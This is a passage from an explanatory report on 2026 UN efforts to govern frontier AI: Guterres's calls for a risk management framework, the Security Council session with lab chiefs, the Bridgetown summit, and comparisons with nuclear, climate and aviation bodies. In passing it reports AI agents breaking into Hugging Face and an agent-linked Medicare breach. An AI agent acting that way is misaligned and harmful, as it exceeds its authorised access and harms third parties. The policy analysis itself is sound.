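| Press conference, 16 September 2026 | Guardrails agreed first by the leading AI powers, and something firmer than isolated pauses |
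| General Assembly, 22 September 2026 | Shared warnings and testing, "responsible pacing", a multilateral framework for managing risk |
| Bridgetown and the Security Council, 23 and 24 November 2026 | That framework within a year, with independent oversight |

Guterres had asked for international rules before. In his 2025 speech, which Mishra reported in *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, he warned that the window for shaping AI was closing. In November 2026, he asked the Security Council for "common baselines", a phrase he had also used in his Geneva speech in July.

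The idea of slowing AI development was new in September. Guterres did not mention a pause or a slower pace in his Geneva and Shanghai speeches. In Geneva he hoped that governance would "catch up with the technology", which would leave all the work to governments. In September he allowed that development itself might have to slow, and discussed what a slowdown would need to succeed.

Guterres also changed his position, or at least his emphasis, on who should act first. *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (Guterres, 2026), the text of his Shanghai speech, says AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Two months later he asked a few countries to open channels and agree on guardrails before everyone else. The two positions are compatible if the small agreement leads to a larger one, but countries without frontier AI have reason to ask when they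 will be included.

The Shanghai speech was also much more favorable to China, its host, than a safety warning would have been. Guterres called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success" because developing countries can adapt open models to their own needs. He did not mention that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has published the weights.

The day after the September press conference, Guterres told Lederer that he wanted a "multilateral mechanism". On 22 September, in his last opening address to the Assembly, he asked leaders to work towards a multilateral AI risk management framework and to create the conditions for pacing AI responsibly, according to Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*. The term "pacing" came from the industry, which had used it in the employees' July letter and Amodei's essay. ABC News' *UN chief says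 power has polarized the world* (2026) reported that he urged AI rivals to manage their shared risks as the Cold War rivals had done.

### Replies from leaders and the Security Council

Trump replied from the same podium that day. He dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and promised to encourage the technology, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron wanted every region to be able to audit the AI systems it uses. He also said a race to build frontier models was already under way and that France would take part.

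Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI that week, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The subject now gets much more attention, but Macron's speech shows that a leader can worry about a race and still want to compete in it.

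The Security Council met on AI on 23 September 2026. Britain had convened its first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that the 2026 meeting, which France called, was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable AI. The speakers included Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into two months earlier.

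Swartz (2026) reports in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* that Altman and Amodei both told the Council that voluntary restraint by companies was not enough. Their statements support Guterres's criticism of voluntary pauses, which their own companies would have to carry out. Altman added that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

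Bengio said the race was "the product of choices" that the companies had made, and that they could slow down if they wanted to. He is right that each company has some freedom, and Anthropic used a little of it in November. But a company's choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do, so even if the companies are to blame, a rule that covers all of them is still needed.

The Council's five permanent members disagreed about who should write such a rule. The Xinhua reporters 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, summarised their statements:

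- France wanted countries to write rules together within the UN and to keep AI's capabilities in step with people's ability to control them.
- Britain said that governments must ensure AI is safe and companies are transparent, and must prepare for accidents.
- China called for solidarity and for equal weight on development and security.
- The United States said that rapid progress was no reason to press the pause button.
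- Russia said that each state should decide its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus.

The American and Russian positions make binding rules from the Council unlikely, and either country could veto them. Russia also insists on talks between governments, while Guterres wants to include companies, scientists and civil society.

### The Bridgetown summit

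On 16 September Guterres said there was no time to prepare a serious summit on AI. According to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), the UN and Barbados held an AI summit in Bridgetown on 23 November, with more than 250 participants from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. It had the mix of participants he had asked for, but not the leaders of the main AI powers. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected experts from China. The organisers left military AI off the agenda and did not plan to negotiate an agreement.

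At the summit, Guterres asked governments for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. allAfrica reported that the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford these things. According to Xinhua, he wanted member states to develop it within a year and to share information about near misses as well as serious incidents.

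Gill had said three days earlier that countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. The United States standards agency published a similar voluntary framework for companies in 2023, the AI Risk Management Framework. Such a document can save officials in a small country years of work, because they do not have to invent tests and reporting rules themselves.

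A voluntary framework doesn't meet the standard that Guterres set in September, when he said that slowing AI would take "more than good intentions", because a government that dislikes the framework can ignore it. Independent oversight would make it stronger, but an overseer needs access to companies' models, which only the companies or their governments can grant. Guterres did not say who the overseer would be in the remarks that Xinhua and allAfrica reported.

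The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries that have none. These measures would spread AI's benefits and help more countries test the models they import, but would do little to slow a race between developers in California and China.

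Guterres returned to the Security Council the next day for a debate on conflict and new technology. According to Xinhua, he asked for baselines, common verification methods and the framework. He also said AI had "set off an uncontrolled race", driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry. In September he had left open whether a race to the bottom had begun.

### An empty chair in January

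A framework due in November 2027 would be the responsibility of Guterres's successor, who had not been chosen as of 4 December. Associated Press' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that the Security Council could not agree and was considering eight candidates. In 2016, the Council had recommended Guterres by 6 October.

Massoud (2026) noted in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* that the UN Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council fails to agree on a candidate. The one precedent is from 1950, when the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, and the General Assembly extended his term by three years.

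The candidates to succeed Guterres include Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile; Macky Sall, a former president of Senegal; and Rafael Grossi, who leads the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*. Until the Assembly appoints someone, nobody can promise that the UN will continue Guterres's work on AI. The selection process also discourages candidates from promising much, because each needs to avoid a veto from the United States, which rejects global control of AI, and from China, which says it wants more of it.

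The Panel and the Dialogue are more secure than the framework because the Assembly created them and a new Secretary-General can't abolish them. But Guterres pushed for them personally, and a successor could give them less attention and fewer staff.

### Climate, nuclear and aviation bodies

Guterres has often compared AI with technologies that governments already manage together. In 2025 he cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety, and in November 2026 he said that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned trust because governments held their makers to account. The international bodies in these fields got their authority in different ways, and AI has only some of what gave each body its authority.

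The Scientific Panel most resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which two UN bodies founded in 1988. Scientists write the climate panel's reports, but representatives of its 195 member governments approve the summaries line by line. An assessment therefore takes five to seven years, but a government can hardly dismiss findings that its own delegates accepted. The AI Panel's members answer to no government, so they published their first report less than five months after the Assembly appointed them. But this also means that the United States, which voted against appointing them, never had to accept the report's findings.

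Climate scientists also work mostly from public measurements of temperature, ice and air. AI companies own much of the best evidence about frontier AI and can withhold it, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. To have authority comparable to the climate panel's, the Panel would need access to this evidence and the right to report what it found. Even the climate panel's authority has limits. Its first report helped produce a treaty in 1992, but the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half.

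The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, can send inspectors into nuclear plants. Its broadest powers come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let inspectors check. In exchange, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Inspectors can measure nuclear material against the amounts plant operators have to account for, and the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb.

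AI chips are a partial equivalent, but they can be smuggled, and better algorithms can make them less important. The greater difference is who must accept inspection. The treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept it and exempts the five recognised nuclear powers, which are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. Inspections of frontier AI would need to start with the leading countries. The nuclear treaty shows that weaker states will accept intrusive checks in exchange for something valuable, but not that the strongest states will.

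The nearer precedent for that is the set of arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each country let the other's inspectors watch it destroy weapons. The two governments negotiated the treaty without the UN.

Aviation may be the most useful comparison. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards but cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. Its standards matter because countries can turn away aircraft whose safety certificates fall short of them. Macron proposed a similar condition for AI in a video message to Bridgetown, arguing that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a market. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

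Aviation's rules on accidents would transfer fairly easily too. After a crash, the country where it happened investigates, the country that built the aircraft can take part, and other countries can read the findings. The aim is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. Guterres's request for openness about near misses would bring this practice to AI. But a foreign regulator can refuse entry to an aircraft, which has to land to earn money, and has no such control over a dangerous model that a company uses inside its own data centre.

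### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Talks on weapons that select and attack targets without human control are the best recent test of how fast countries can write AI rules at the UN. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2013. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draw up a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

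In his 2025 speech to the Security Council, Guterres asked for a binding treaty by 2026. Three days after the Geneva decision, he was still asking governments to start negotiating one. If the experts finish on time, countries will have a draft in late 2028, 15 years after the talks began. At the doubling rate the Scientific Panel cited in July, the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete would become 11 to 64 times as long during the two years of drafting.

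Much of the delay comes from the need for consensus. The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons with more than 120 parties, any one of which can block a text. If each of 120 governments independently had a 99% chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. Real governments influence one another, and most would not oppose a popular text alone. But a great power can do so, and it has the most to lose from rules on weapons it is developing.

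Governments have moved much faster when they did not wait for every country to agree. In October 1996 Canada invited willing countries to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the talks that required consensus, and 14 months later 122 governments signed the treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty still did a great deal of good because many of the countries that joined had laid mines or suffered from them. A treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would leave out most of the developers it was meant to restrain.

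The UN can produce evidence quickly because no single government can block the work. The Assembly created the Scientific Panel in August 2025 and had its first report 11 months later. Binding rules come slowly, if at all, because an objection from a powerful government is often enough to stop them.

### Everyone together, or the leading powers first

An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the danger from frontier AI, and would be quicker to negotiate and easier to revise than one among all UN members. Their officials might also show each other test results that they would never show the whole General Assembly.

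One argument for a UN role is that AI can harm people in countries that have no say in how it is tested. Australia, for example, had no say over how OpenAI tested its agents before the Medicare breach. Poorer countries are less able to protect themselves. Gill, citing the World Bank, said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. He argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because only it represents the whole world.

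These countries would raise different problems. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados was asked in Bridgetown whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's AI in an emergency. She said yes, and that it should be a condition of sale. American and Chinese negotiators have less reason to think of this, because their own companies build the models. Two powers negotiating alone might also agree on safety rules that happened to protect their companies from new competitors.

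An agreement among a few countries would eventually need others to join. A register of AI chips fails if smugglers can send chips through a country that keeps no records, and a limit on training runs fails if a company can move its data centre to a country that has not signed.

The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests how the two approaches could fit together. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other governments demanded changes and won a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, and nearly every country has since joined. Guterres described a similar order in September, with the leading powers first and a multilateral mechanism later. The treaty's history is also a warning to countries other than the leading powers, since those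 without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the nuclear powers never kept that promise.

Countries without frontier AI could guard against a similar disappointment by organising before the leading powers settle their terms. Some have started to do so around a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it. That is only a sixth of the UN's members, but such a group can offer or refuse things that AI companies want, including customers, sites for data centres and, from the Netherlands, the machines that print the most advanced chips.
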